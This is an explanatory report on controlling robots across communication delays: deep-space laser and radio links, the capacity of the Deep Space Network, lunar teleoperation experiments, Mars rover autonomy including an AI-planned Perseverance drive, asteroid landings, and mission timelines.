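A laser beam spreads much less than a radio beam, so more of its power reaches the receiver, but it is harder to aim. DSOC's ground team pointed a laser of several kilowatts at Psyche as a beacon, and the transceiver used it to aim its own beam to within microradians. At 400 million kilometres, an error of one microradian moves the beam 400 kilometres. *The Accretion Explorer Interferometer (AEI)* (2026), a design study for a space observatory, proposes establishing a radio link first and using it to point the laser.

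JPL's *NASA’s Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025) reports that the ground transmitter sometimes worked through thin cloud, but that bad weather also closed ground stations. A regular service would need stations around the world so that at least one usually had a clear sky. In July 2025, ESA made its first laser link with a deep-space probe when it contacted DSOC from about 265 million kilometres away.

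DSOC completed its 65th and last pass in September 2025, at a distance of 351 million kilometres. Over two years, its ground stations received 13.6 terabits (1.7 terabytes), which would take about 14 hours to send at the top rate. The team had only about one pass a week, so the total does not measure what a permanent service could deliver.

Dust can also block lasers on the Martian surface. *On the feasibility of laser satellite communications from the Martian surface* (2025) calculated that in typical conditions a laser could reach a satellite from anywhere on the planet, but that in dustier conditions some regions would have months when no link is possible, even with the satellite directly overhead. A factory could communicate more reliably by sending data by radio to an orbiter, which could then relay it to Earth by laser.

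Solar conjunction also interrupts laser links. *Two-Leg Deep Space Relay Architectures* (2022) identifies sunlight as by far the largest source of noise for an optical link, so a receiver cannot point too close to the Sun. Psyche passed behind the Sun in autumn 2024, and DSOC's team made no passes between the end of July and December.

### Waiting for an antenna

NASA communicates with distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, which has large radio dishes in California, Spain and Australia. As Earth turns, at least one site usually has a line of sight to any given spacecraft. The network serves more than 40 missions, and mission teams often request more antenna time than it can provide.

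According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (2023), demand for the network sometimes exceeded supply by 40%, and NASA studies projected that it would exceed supply by about 50% by the 2030s. At least seven times in 21 months, the Perseverance team could not get the data it needed to plan the rover's next movements and had to wait for another opening. In December 2022, a hardware failure at the California site stopped tracking there for 33 hours, and missions across the network lost about 150 hours of contact.

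Lazio (2025), in *On the Size of the Mission Suite*, is less pessimistic. He considers some excess demand desirable because spacecraft sometimes bunch together in one part of the sky, and a network big enough for those weeks would leave dishes idle at other times. He estimates that the network could serve between 40 and 70 missions, depending on how much time each one gets. The higher figure assumes that any spacecraft can use any dish, which is not true today. Spacecraft at Mars have an advantage because one dish can receive signals from up to four of them at once.

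Artemis flights to the Moon take up a large share of the Deep Space Network's antenna time. In 2022, Artemis I used more than 900 hours over 25 days, and data from several science missions arrived late or had to be cut back. For Artemis II in April 2026, the James Webb Space Telescope's planners prepared for about a quarter of their usual access, according to STScI's *Artemis II’s April 1st Launch Impact on JWST Science Operations* (2026). The network performed better than it had during Artemis I, partly because the flight was shorter and carried fewer small satellites, according to Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026).

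The network has also lost the use of its largest dish in California. On 16 September 2025, the 70-metre antenna turned too far while tracking the Juno spacecraft, straining its cables and breaking water pipes, which flooded the building. Operators had accidentally bypassed safeguards while troubleshooting, and the last mechanical safeguard was already broken. NASA (2026) expects the antenna back by October 2028, after upgrades it had already planned, and says the other 13 dishes are meeting all tracking needs.

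A new 34-metre dish began work at the same site on 3 August 2026, and another should follow in Australia in 2029, according to NASA (2026). California now has four dishes of this size, which together have about 94% of the collecting area of the 70-metre antenna. While they work as a group, they cannot track spacecraft elsewhere in the sky.

### New relays at Mars

Starlust's *NASA resumes efforts to reconnect with MAVEN as solar conjunction ends* describes how the loss of MAVEN removed one of the four orbiters that relay data for NASA's rovers. On 1 September 2026, NASA chose Blue Origin to build and operate a dedicated relay orbiter under a contract worth up to about $700 million. Blue Origin must deliver it by the end of 2028, and NASA (2026) expects it to be working at Mars by 2030.

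The delivery deadline leaves little time for delays, because an orbiter that misses the December 2028 launch window has to wait until about January 2031. An orbiter at Mars would raise data rates, but it would still lose contact with Earth during solar conjunction, when the Sun blocks signals from both the orbiter and the planet.

### What a factory on Mars would need to send

The next table estimates the link time for an imagined factory. Its 10,000 sensors each produce one 16-bit reading per second. It also takes 1,000 two-megabyte inspection photographs a day, and twenty cameras record video continuously at 5 Mbps. The table assumes a radio rate of 1 Mbps, which is generous when Mars is far away.

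| Data | Amount | Radio, 1 Mbps | Laser, Mars far, 8.3 Mbps | Laser, Mars near, 267 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day of sensor readings | 1.7 GB | 3.8 hours | 28 minutes | 52 seconds |
| One day of photographs | 2 GB | 4.4 hours | 32 minutes | 1 minute |
| One day of video from all cameras | 1,080 GB | 100 days | 12 days | 9 hours |
| Drawings for a new part | 0.1 GB | 13 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 3 seconds |

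Sending the readings and photographs together takes just over eight hours by radio. Lazio considers eight hours of antenna time on most days a reasonable assumption for a mission, so one factory would use all of a normal allocation. Radio is too slow for continuous video, and a laser like DSOC's would also be too slow for most of the synodic period.

A message takes longer to transmit than to travel if it is larger than the data rate multiplied by the one-way light delay. At 1 Mbps and a delay of 22 minutes, this threshold is 165 megabytes. With the laser at the same distance, it is about 1.4 gigabytes. A faster link would hardly help with smaller messages, because they spend most of their time travelling. An alarm with a few photographs is far below both thresholds, while an hour of video from one camera, at 2.25 gigabytes, is above both.

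Bandwidth also limits how much evidence a team has when it designs the next machine. A link running at 1 Mbps for eight hours a day would return about 1.9 terabytes in the 521 days between arrival and the next launch, less than two days of video from all twenty cameras. The factory would have to store its recordings and send only the parts that might explain a fault. Mavrakis and colleagues suggest filtering data before transmission with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. That saves a lot of link time, but a filter built around known faults may discard the first signs of a new one.

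Sending data to Mars is less of a problem, because drawings and software are small compared with video, and Earth can use large dishes and powerful transmitters. Even at 10 kilobits per second, a hundredth of the radio rate in the table, sending the drawings for a new part would take 22 hours.

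## Experiments and practice in driving lunar robots from Earth

A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. That is short enough for a person on Earth to steer a lunar robot while watching its camera feed, but the delay makes steering difficult because the picture lags behind the robot's movements. An operator who keeps turning the robot until the picture looks right will turn it too far.

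*Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) uses control theory to explain that a correction arriving half a cycle late pushes a machine further in the direction it is already swinging. With a 3-second delay, this happens to any to-and-fro motion that repeats every 6 seconds. An operator can avoid it by moving the machine very slowly, or by stopping after each move until the picture shows the result.

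### Move and wait

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of MIT began to measure the effect of delay in the early 1960s. In one experiment, operators used a simple remote hand to grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. The hand could only open, close and move in two directions. The operators made a move, waited to see the result, then made the next one, a strategy now called move and wait. Ferrell wrote his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), on the subject.

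The operators did this so consistently that a simple formula predicts how long they took:

completion time = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

The reaction time is about 0.2 seconds. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises with the logarithm of the distance the hand has to travel divided by the tolerance for where it stops, so each halving of the tolerance adds about the same number of waits.

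Ferrell's remote hand was much simpler than an industrial robot arm. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the work with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He produced a 3.5-second delay by running videotape from one recorder to another 26 inches away. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it onto a peg, in 360 trials altogether.

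Nobody told the students how to deal with the delay, but all of them adopted a move-and-wait strategy. The tasks took about ten times as long as they did without delay. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more time than the delay.

The delay affected precise work most. With it, the students took significantly longer to fit the plate onto the peg with 3 millimetres of clearance than with 13, though the times were about the same when there was no delay. They also had trouble holding the controls still for 3.5 seconds because even breathing moved their hands. Black therefore recommended a brake that locks the arm while the operator waits.

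Delay has a similar effect on driving. Mellinkoff and Bailey (2017), in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations*, had two operators search for painted rocks in a crater-like bowl in Colorado, using only a small rover's cameras. They took 188 seconds on average to find a rock when the delay was at most 0.4 seconds, and 470 seconds when it was 2.6 seconds. The extra 282 seconds equal about a hundred of the longer delays.

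In a separate experiment with little delay, the same team varied the number of pictures per second. The average search took 125 seconds at six pictures per second, 151 at five and 240 at four. The team concluded that operators need at least five pictures per second.

The move-and-wait strategy preserves accuracy only if the operator is free to wait. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, people switched to it when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. They still traced a path accurately but took longer. When the experimenters made them keep to a set pace, their accuracy fell sharply, and some could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

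### Predictive displays and supervised autonomy

A predictive display shows the operator a simulated robot that responds to commands immediately. The real robot receives the same commands after the delay. Japan used this method with the robot arm on its satellite ETS-7, where the round-trip delay could reach 7 seconds, according to *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (2018).

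*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites an experiment in which a simple predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20%. This gain is modest compared with the tenfold slowdown Black measured, although the tasks were different.

The display is only as accurate as its model of the surroundings. If the model puts a bolt hole a few millimetres from its true position, the simulated bolt goes in while the real one hits metal. But if the model is almost perfect, a programmer can automate the task and no longer needs an operator. Penin and Matsumoto call this the Roseborough dilemma. Engineers accept an imperfect model and build the robot's wrist or its control program to yield slightly on contact, which absorbs small errors. Digging is harder to predict than assembly because the simulation would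 have to show how soil and buried rocks will move.

In *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), the robot's software predicts what the operator will do over the next few seconds and starts moving the robot early, so the video matches the operator's movements despite a delay of 1 to 2 seconds. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests whether existing video-generating models can predict what a vehicle's camera will show.

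Supervised autonomy reduces how often an operator must wait for a delayed signal. The operator tells the robot to pick up a block, and the robot makes the dozen small corrections itself. In NASA-funded experiments with a 3-second delay, operators had an advantage when they could write short programs of movements for the robot's arm to carry out. The method also helps when there is no delay, because a robot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

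### Why the real delay is longer than 2.6 seconds

The 2.6-second figure covers only the light delay on a direct path. Black put the round trip at 5 to 6 seconds when the signal passes through a relay satellite, citing a colleague's information about the Apollo flights.

Computers and relay stations can delay a signal more than distance does. According to Penin and Matsumoto, a command to a robot in low Earth orbit and its reply need at least 0.4 seconds, but typically took 5 to 7 seconds, mainly because relay stations had to process the data. The same overhead on a lunar link would bring the total to roughly 7 to 9 seconds.

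Better equipment can remove much of this overhead. In 2013, astronauts on the International Space Station drove NASA's K10 rover on Earth with a delay of only 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. Their signals went through relay satellites about 36,000 kilometres up, so light travel time accounts for about half a second of the delay.

Robots on the far side of the Moon need a relay because the Moon blocks direct signals from Earth. Mellinkoff and Bailey give 2.6 seconds as the best case for a relay about 65,000 kilometres beyond the Moon, but that is the delay for a direct link. A round trip to the surface through such a relay would take about 3.4 seconds, so their experiment probably understates the difficulty of driving there from Earth.

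### Rovers on the Moon

The Soviet Union was the first to drive a robot on the Moon. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in January 1973. Each had a crew of five on Earth: a commander, a driver, a navigator, an engineer and an operator who kept the antenna pointed at Earth.

The crew steered from still pictures, which Lunokhod 2 sent every 3 to 21 seconds, depending on the setting. At its top speed of about 2 km/h, the rover covered 1.4 metres during the 2.6-second light delay, but almost 12 metres during the longest interval between pictures. The slow camera could therefore be a much bigger handicap than the distance to the Moon.

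Lunokhod 2 drove 39 kilometres at that picture rate, which is far below the five per second that Mellinkoff and Bailey recommend. Their threshold applies to continuous steering with little delay. An operator who stops after each move needs only one new picture before the next move.

The table compares rovers that people have controlled from Earth. The averages include the two-week lunar nights, when solar-powered rovers normally shut down.

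| Rover | Landed | Distance | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunokhod 1 (Soviet Union) | November 1970 | 10.5 km | 301 days | 35 m |
| Lunokhod 2 (Soviet Union) | January 1973 | 39 km | 116 days | 336 m |
| Yutu (China) | December 2013 | 115 m | 42 days, until it could no longer move | 2.7 m |
| Yutu-2 (China) | January 2019 | 1.6 km by September 2024 | 2,086 days | 0.8 m |
| Pragyan (India) | August 2023 | about 100 m | about 10 days | about 10 m |

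Lunokhod 2 covered more than 400 times as much ground per day as Yutu-2, although the light delay was almost the same. The relay satellite that Yutu-2 needs on the far side adds less than a second. Yutu-2's controllers plan short drives from stereo pictures and stop often to use its instruments, so its low daily average is weak evidence of how fast a person could drive a lunar truck along a known road.

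Lunokhod 2 also benefited from experience with Lunokhod 1. Its designers added a higher navigation camera, which gave the driver a better view of the ground ahead. Lunokhod 2 landed 26 months after the first rover, though the team did not have to wait that long for a launch window to the Moon.

Lunokhod 2 was lost after it drove into a crater on 9 May 1973. According to a later account by the planetary geologist Alexander Basilevsky, its open lid, which carried the solar panel, touched the crater wall and picked up soil. When the lid closed, the soil fell onto the radiator that cooled the rover. Lunokhod 2 overheated, and its signal stopped on 11 May. A driver with live video might have avoided the wall, but the accident also exposed a weakness in the design, since closing the lid could drop soil onto the radiator.

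Many lunar rovers were lost before they could drive. A Soviet rover was destroyed during launch in 1969, and India's first Pragyan crashed with its lander in 2019. The Emirati rover Rashid crashed in 2023, and the lander carrying the American rover Iris failed to reach the Moon in 2024. In 2025, another American rover, MAPP, was stuck on a lander that had tipped over, and the European-built Tenacious crashed. Signal delay to the rovers caused none of these losses.

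In January 2024, two small Japanese robots, LEV-1 and LEV-2, left their lander just before it touched down on the Moon and then moved autonomously. LEV-2 photographed the lander, and LEV-1 sent the picture to Earth. Full autonomy can be simpler than control from Earth when a robot has a short, well-defined job.

### Operators in orbit

An operator can also avoid most of the delay by moving closer. Mellinkoff and Bailey use a delay of 0.4 seconds, or a distance of about 60,000 kilometres, as the limit for control that feels immediate. A crew in lunar orbit or at a lunar base could work within that limit.

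Astronauts on the International Space Station have tested this by controlling robots on Earth. In Analog-1, a European experiment in November 2019, Luca Parmitano drove a rover in a hangar in the Netherlands and used its arm to collect rocks. The round-trip delay was about 0.8 seconds. His joystick reproduced the forces on the robot's hand, so he could feel when it touched a rock. Black's students had no such feedback and sometimes pressed the arm against the table without noticing, which added several moves and waits.

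Surface Avatar, a later series led by the German Aerospace Center with ESA, gave one astronaut several robots to manage. In July 2025, Jonny Kim worked with four robots that were at a site near Munich, including a humanoid and a four-legged one. He could control a robot directly or give it a task to do on its own. This lets an astronaut step in when one robot gets stuck while the others keep working.

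These tests show that a person in orbit can do useful work through a robot on the ground, but not that doing so is worth the cost. Each test used a few highly trained people for a few hours. A crew in lunar orbit would also need a spacecraft, supplies and protection from radiation. Gateway, the lunar station now on hold, could have housed such operators. A larger team on Earth would work more slowly but could operate the robots in shifts all day.

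### A task of 200 moves

Suppose a robot needs 200 moves to dig a trench or assemble a frame, and the operator checks a picture after each one. The next table applies Sheridan and Ferrell's formula with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. A round-trip delay of 40 minutes is typical when Mars is far from Earth.

| Time for each move | No delay | 3-second delay | 40-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 12 minutes | 5.6 days |
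| 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 27 minutes | 5.6 days |
| 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 111 minutes | 5.6 days |

At lunar distance, how much the communication delay slows a task depends mainly on how long each move takes. A task made up of half-second corrections, like those in Black's experiment, takes about seven times as long. A digger that needs 30 seconds for each scoop takes 11% longer, or 27% longer if the total delay is 8 seconds.

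With a delay of 40 minutes, how long each move takes hardly matters, because the robot spends almost all its time waiting. Finishing in 5.6 days would also require an operator and an antenna around the clock. With eight hours of contact a day, the operator could check 12 moves a day, and the task would take 17 days.

If the robot can safely make ten moves between checks, it waits 20 times instead of 200. At 5 seconds per move, the task then takes 18 minutes with a 3-second delay and about 14 hours with a 40-minute delay. This autonomy saves only nine minutes on the Moon but five days on Mars, where rover teams already send long lists of instructions at once.

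### From wooden blocks to industrial work

The finding from these experiments most likely to hold for industrial machines is that task time increases linearly with delay. Several studies found this with different equipment, and *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* derives it for a robot moving along a straight path. The number of waits is much harder to apply to other machines, because it depends on the tool, the camera and the clearance between parts. Engineers could reduce it by designing parts with wide, tapered openings that guide a bolt into place.

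Mistakes could add far more time than the formula predicts. When one of Black's students made a serious error, the trial was stopped and repeated later, so the completion times leave out the time needed to recover. Recovery could take much longer on the Moon than in a laboratory, where someone can pick up a fallen block. A dropped bolt may jam a robot's joint, and another robot may have to spend hours removing it.

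The experiments were also short. Black chose simple tasks partly because long ones tired his subjects when the picture was delayed. His students had 4.5 hours of practice, and a session of 20 trials took less than half an hour once they were used to the work. Professional operators would become more skilled over months, but they would also have to stay alert through whole shifts. The experiments do not show whether the added skill would outweigh the fatigue.

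An industry can make up for some lost time with more machines. A robot that makes 5-second moves with a 3-second delay needs 8.2 seconds per move, so 164 robots could do the work of 100 without delay. With a 40-minute delay and a check after every move, the same output would require about 48,000 robots. The delay on the Moon therefore mostly adds expense and does not prevent people on Earth from running a mine there.

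Adding machines does not help with a process that cannot pause. Molten metal keeps cooling and a loaded conveyor keeps moving while the operator waits for a picture. The surgery experiment is a small-scale indication of what happens when people have to keep up despite a delay. Even at lunar distance, such processes would need automatic control on site, with people on Earth setting the targets and deciding what to do after a shutdown.

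## How Mars rovers and asteroid probes work across minutes of delay

Because signals take minutes to reach Mars, a rover's team sends instructions for at least a whole Martian day, or sol, at a time and sees the results after the rover has carried them out. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day.

### One sol of rover work

NASA's Curiosity rover has worked this way since 2012. Gaines, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, describe its daily cycle:

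1. Downlink. Late in the Martian afternoon, the rover sends pictures and readings to an orbiter, which relays them to Earth.
2. Assessment. Engineers check the rover's condition and whether it completed the last plan.
3. Planning. Scientists choose rocks to study, drivers plot a route from the new pictures, and the team turns the plan into commands and checks them.
4. Uplink. The team sends the commands the next Martian morning.
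5. Execution. The rover works through the commands during the day.

According to USGS's *Working Mars Time*, planners start at about 16:00 Mars time and have the commands ready to send at 08:00 the next morning. Even when Mars is farthest away, signal travel takes up only 44 minutes of those 16 hours.

Relay passes take up more of the schedule. Pereira (2025) writes in *Scheduling Resources on the Deep Space Network and the Mars Relay Network* that rovers rely on orbiters because their antennas are small and Mars's rotation hides Earth from them for about 12 hours a day. Mission teams negotiate these passes two weeks at a time. In a case study, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) found that Curiosity typically has three to five passes a sol after the morning uplink, but some deliver their data too late for the next planning shift. Engineers call the last pass that delivers data in time the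 decisional pass, and photographs the rover takes after it cannot influence the next plan.

To keep up with the rover, planners would have to start work 40 minutes later every day, which moves their shift around the clock in about five weeks. Curiosity's team did this for three months, then returned to daytime hours because the schedule was tiring. Since then, the rover's afternoon data have often reached Earth at night, and the Martian morning has passed before the day shift can finish a plan. On the sol (Martian day) in between, which engineers call a restricted sol, the team usually avoids driving because a drive would leave the next plan without pictures of the rover's new surroundings.

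In a rough calculation, shortening the planning shift helps a rover team far more than removing the light delay would. Suppose Mars is at its farthest from Earth, people work only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the next uplink comes 16 hours after the decisional pass, which returns the data needed for planning. A team that needs 8 hours to plan can then finish in time on about 39% of days, and a team that needs 5 hours on about 64%. Removing the light delay would add only 3 percentage points in either case. JPL engineers gave Perseverance, which landed in 2021, a five-hour planning timeline, though even that left them no time to spare.

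### Driving without waiting for Earth

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, lets the rover cross ground that nobody on Earth has seen from close up. People set waypoints, typically about 120 metres apart on long drives. As the rover moves, it takes a pair of pictures roughly every metre. Its software turns them into a height map and picks a path clear of rocks and steep slopes. Earlier rovers had to stop for about two minutes at each step to do this, but Perseverance has a second computer for processing images and usually keeps moving.

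In spring 2022, the team used AutoNav to hurry to an ancient river delta. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, report that the rover drove 5.06 km in 31 sols and that its software planned 94.8% of the distance. They compare this with the fastest 5 km by each earlier rover:

| Rover | Sols needed to drive 5 km |
|---|---|
| Spirit | 594 |
| Opportunity | 96 |
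| Curiosity | 240 |
| Perseverance | 31 |

The team achieved part of the gain by cutting back science, cancelling some midday relay passes and choosing a route that suited AutoNav, even though that route was twice as long as the straight line. Wheel damage had also discouraged Curiosity's drivers from using their own version of the software. Still, if a machine has to travel 5 km to its work site, moving at Perseverance's pace instead of Curiosity's would save about 215 of the 521 days between arrival and the next launch.

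According to the campaign's log, communication passes, during which the rover generally has to stand still, limited the driving time on 14 of the 24 drives. A low Sun, which spoils the camera images, limited eight more. Difficult terrain limited one drive, and a science observation limited the other. The team never managed to plan more than 4.25 hours of driving in a sol.

The drivers also found a way to use restricted sols, by sending the previous drive again with waypoints added at the end. The rover resumed from whichever leg it had reached. Perseverance covered 700 metres in three sols this way, even though the people planning each drive did not know where the previous one had ended.

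The reported share of autonomous driving depends on what counts as autonomous. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover used AutoNav to evaluate 88% of the 17.7 km it drove in its first Mars year. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 30 km and reports that the rover steered around hazards by itself for 75% of that distance. Including drives on which it mapped the ground but did not use the map to choose its path raises the share to 91%. Both shares are far above the roughly 5% that Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* gives for Spirit and Opportunity.

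Until recently, Perseverance's long drives often ended because its position had become too uncertain. The rover tracks its movement by comparing successive pictures, and small errors can add up to 35 metres. During the 2022 campaign, it stopped 470 metres into a three-sol plan because the software could no longer guarantee that it would avoid two craters. People on Earth then had to match a panorama with orbital images, which could take a day or more. Since February 2026, software on the rover has been able to do this in about two minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it located the rover correctly every time.

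Better positioning does not help where AutoNav can't find a path. In March 2024, Perseverance entered ground too rough for AutoNav's cautious settings, and for two months people planned each drive only as far as they could see. The 35 drives in that period averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

Perseverance set a record for driving on another world on 11 October 2026, when its odometer reached 45.22 km (Verma, 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*). It took five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost 15 to drive nearly as far, though Opportunity depended on solar power. Two months before the record, Perseverance was about 200 metres short, a distance it could have covered in one drive, but it stayed in the area to study ancient rocks. Autonomy had removed most of the waiting within a drive, but the scientists still needed time to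 examine what they had found.

### Choosing rocks and plotting routes

When a drive ends, a rover may have hours of daylight left before anyone on Earth sees where it has stopped. The AEGIS software uses this time to find the outlines of rocks in a picture, rank them by features scientists have specified, such as size and brightness, and point an instrument at the highest-ranked ones. Curiosity uses it to aim ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock and determines its composition from the flash.

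According to JPL, more than 93% of the targets that AEGIS selected in its first year on Curiosity were what scientists wanted, compared with about 24% expected from blind pointing. This comparison does not show whether AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist would. ChemCam's average also rose from 255 to 311 laser shots a sol after the software was installed, although other changes in the rover's work may have contributed. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

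The software is also useful when data go missing. On 30 March 2026, Curiosity's data did not arrive in time for planning, and the team did not know exactly where the rover was. They planned two AEGIS observations and many atmospheric measurements, none of which required knowing the rover's position (Schwenzer, 2026, *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852-4858*).

People still decide what is worth measuring. Perseverance's PIXL instrument can spend longer on a point if its composition meets set criteria, but *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that this does not explain the geology or test the places the instrument skips.

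Another program on Perseverance, the onboard scheduler, recovers the extra time that planners allow because they cannot predict exactly how long each activity will take. According to JPL, the scheduler can start the next activity when one finishes early, and a later version can add activities if there is enough time and energy.

Perseverance's AutoNav looks only about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, so people on Earth normally plot the general route. In a December 2025 test, JPL gave this job to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for two drives. Claude used orbital images and slope data to place the waypoints, then wrote the commands. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, NASA reports.

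Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the engineers made only minor changes. For example, they adjusted the route at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, using ground-level pictures that the model did not have. They estimated that the method would halve route-planning time. Neither organisation published a measured comparison with human planners, and two drives are too few to show how often such routes would fail. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring generative AI for this work.

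The model ran on Earth, so it could shorten the planning shift but not the wait for a relay pass. By the earlier calculation, shorter planning could still make a large difference, provided the rest of the shift's work also speeds up.

### Touching down on an asteroid

A rover in trouble can usually stand still until the next morning, while a probe descending to an asteroid may hit the surface before an answer from Earth arrives. When NASA's OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020, signals took about 18.5 minutes each way, so the probe had to guide itself through the last part of its descent.

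OSIRIS-REx carried a catalogue of surface features, such as boulders and small craters, that its team had built from earlier pictures. Its software used the probe's estimated position and the Sun's current angle to calculate how each feature should look, then searched for it in the latest camera image. If the features were not where the software expected them, it corrected the position estimate. The probe then adjusted two engine burns, about 125 and 54 metres above the ground. It also carried a map of hazards and would have backed away at a height of 5 metres if it had been heading for one. It touched down within about a metre of its target.

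The descent took about four and a half hours and followed 22 months of work at Bennu, during which the team mapped the surface, chose a site and rehearsed the approach twice. The team had planned for a clear area 50 metres across but had to settle for one about 16 metres wide, so it switched from laser guidance to picture matching to hit the smaller target.

In October 2018, Japan's Hayabusa2 probe dropped a reflective ball about 10 centimetres across onto the asteroid Ryugu to serve as a landmark. Before touching down in February 2019, the probe photographed the ground with and without a flash and subtracted one picture from the other, which left the ball as a bright spot. The team had already worked out the ball's position relative to the landing site, so the probe could steer by the ball. It landed about a metre from the centre of the site, which was 6 metres across.

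People on Earth guided most of Hayabusa2's descent to the asteroid Ryugu. They compared its pictures with a model of the asteroid and sent corrections until it was about 50 metres up, and then the probe steered itself. The descent followed eight months of study, including a delay of about four months while the team looked for a safe way to land among the boulders.

Onboard control also protected Hayabusa2 in May 2019, when a problem with its altimeter readings interrupted a descent to drop another marker and the probe climbed away by itself. The team succeeded two weeks later. It could try again so soon because the probe was already at the asteroid and needed no new hardware.

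### Repairs and long unattended work

Stopping safely is much easier to automate than finding out what went wrong. In early 2024, Perseverance's engineers halted driving for about two weeks because some brakes had closed while the motors were still turning too fast. One motor had already had three of the five such events the team allows it over the mission. The engineers found that pairs of brakes shared a control channel, so one brake could not close until the other motor had stopped. They fixed the problem by changing nine settings in the motor software. For a later brake fault, they measured closing times on the rover's twin on Earth and lengthened a timer from 110 to 250 milliseconds.

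People have also done the improvising. For example, Curiosity's team worked out how to survey gravity with the rover's motion sensors, according to Gaines and colleagues. No rover or asteroid probe has replaced one of its own broken parts or made itself a new tool, and a factory that had to wait for spare parts from Earth would need to do both.

AutoNav does not cover every driving hazard either. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that a height map leaves out some things that affect a drive, such as how much the wheels will slip or how soft the soil is. People mark possible sand traps for Perseverance by hand.

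These missions have also done little physical work. Perseverance collected 28 samples in its first 1,266 sols, or about one every 45 sols. The rover's team reviews its condition at every planning shift, and the longest routine break in commands is the two-week pause at solar conjunction. An industrial plant would have to keep working for years as its tools wore out and its raw material varied.

A proposed lunar rover called Endurance would come closer to that kind of independence. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) describes a rover that would drive 2,000 km in four years, by day and night, with less frequent oversight than Mars rovers get. Perseverance would take about 34 years to cover that distance at the pace of its 2022 campaign.

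## How long past missions spent in development, transit and operations

NASA announced the Perseverance rover more than seven and a half years before launch, and the flight to Mars took seven months. The dates of past missions give a rough idea of how much time better design tools and automated factories could save, since these would mainly shorten development.

The table covers ten missions. Approval is the decision that committed an agency to the mission, such as NASA's choice of OSIRIS-REx in May 2011, which NASASpaceflight (2018) reports. The OSIRIS-REx mission's *Mission Timeline* gives most of its later dates. For DART, a NASA probe that crashed into a small asteroid to change its orbit, the table uses the start of preliminary design as the approval date.

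| Mission | Target | Approved | Launched | Arrived | Main work ended | Samples landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clementine | Moon | Mar 1992 | Jan 1994 | Feb 1994 | May 1994 | |
| Mars Pathfinder | Mars | Oct 1993 | Dec 1996 | Jul 1997 | Sep 1997 | |
| NEAR | Asteroid Eros | Dec 1993 | Feb 1996 | Feb 2000 | Feb 2001 | |
| OSIRIS-REx | Asteroid Bennu | May 2011 | Sep 2016 | Dec 2018 | May 2021 | Sep 2023 |
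| Hayabusa2 | Asteroid Ryugu | May 2011 | Dec 2014 | Jun 2018 | Nov 2019 | Dec 2020 |
| Perseverance | Mars | Dec 2012 | Jul 2020 | Feb 2021 | Jan 2023 | |
| Tianwen-1 | Mars | Jan 2016 | Jul 2020 | Feb 2021 | Jun 2022 | |
| Psyche | Asteroid Psyche | Jan 2017 | Oct 2023 | Aug 2029 (plan) | Oct 2031 (plan) | |
| DART | Asteroid Dimorphos | Jun 2017 | Nov 2021 | Sep 2022 | Oct 2022 | |
| Tianwen-2 | Asteroid Kamoʻoalewa | Uncertain | May 2025 | Jul 2026 (plan) | Apr 2027 (plan) | Nov 2027 (plan) |

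The next table gives the length of each phase in months, with its share of the whole mission in brackets. The lengths are differences between calendar months, so a figure can be off by a month. A spacecraft usually sends its first data within days of arriving, so the last column is also roughly the time from approval to the first result.

| Mission | Development | Transit | Main work | Return | Approval to arrival |
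|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clementine | 22 (85%) | 1 (4%) | 3 (12%) | | 1.9 years |
| Mars Pathfinder | 38 (81%) | 7 (15%) | 2 (4%) | | 3.8 years |
| NEAR | 26 (30%) | 48 (56%) | 12 (14%) | | 6.2 years |
| OSIRIS-REx | 64 (43%) | 27 (18%) | 29 (20%) | 28 (19%) | 7.6 years |
| Hayabusa2 | 43 (37%) | 42 (37%) | 17 (15%) | 13 (11%) | 7.1 years |
| Perseverance | 91 (75%) | 7 (6%) | 23 (19%) | | 8.2 years |
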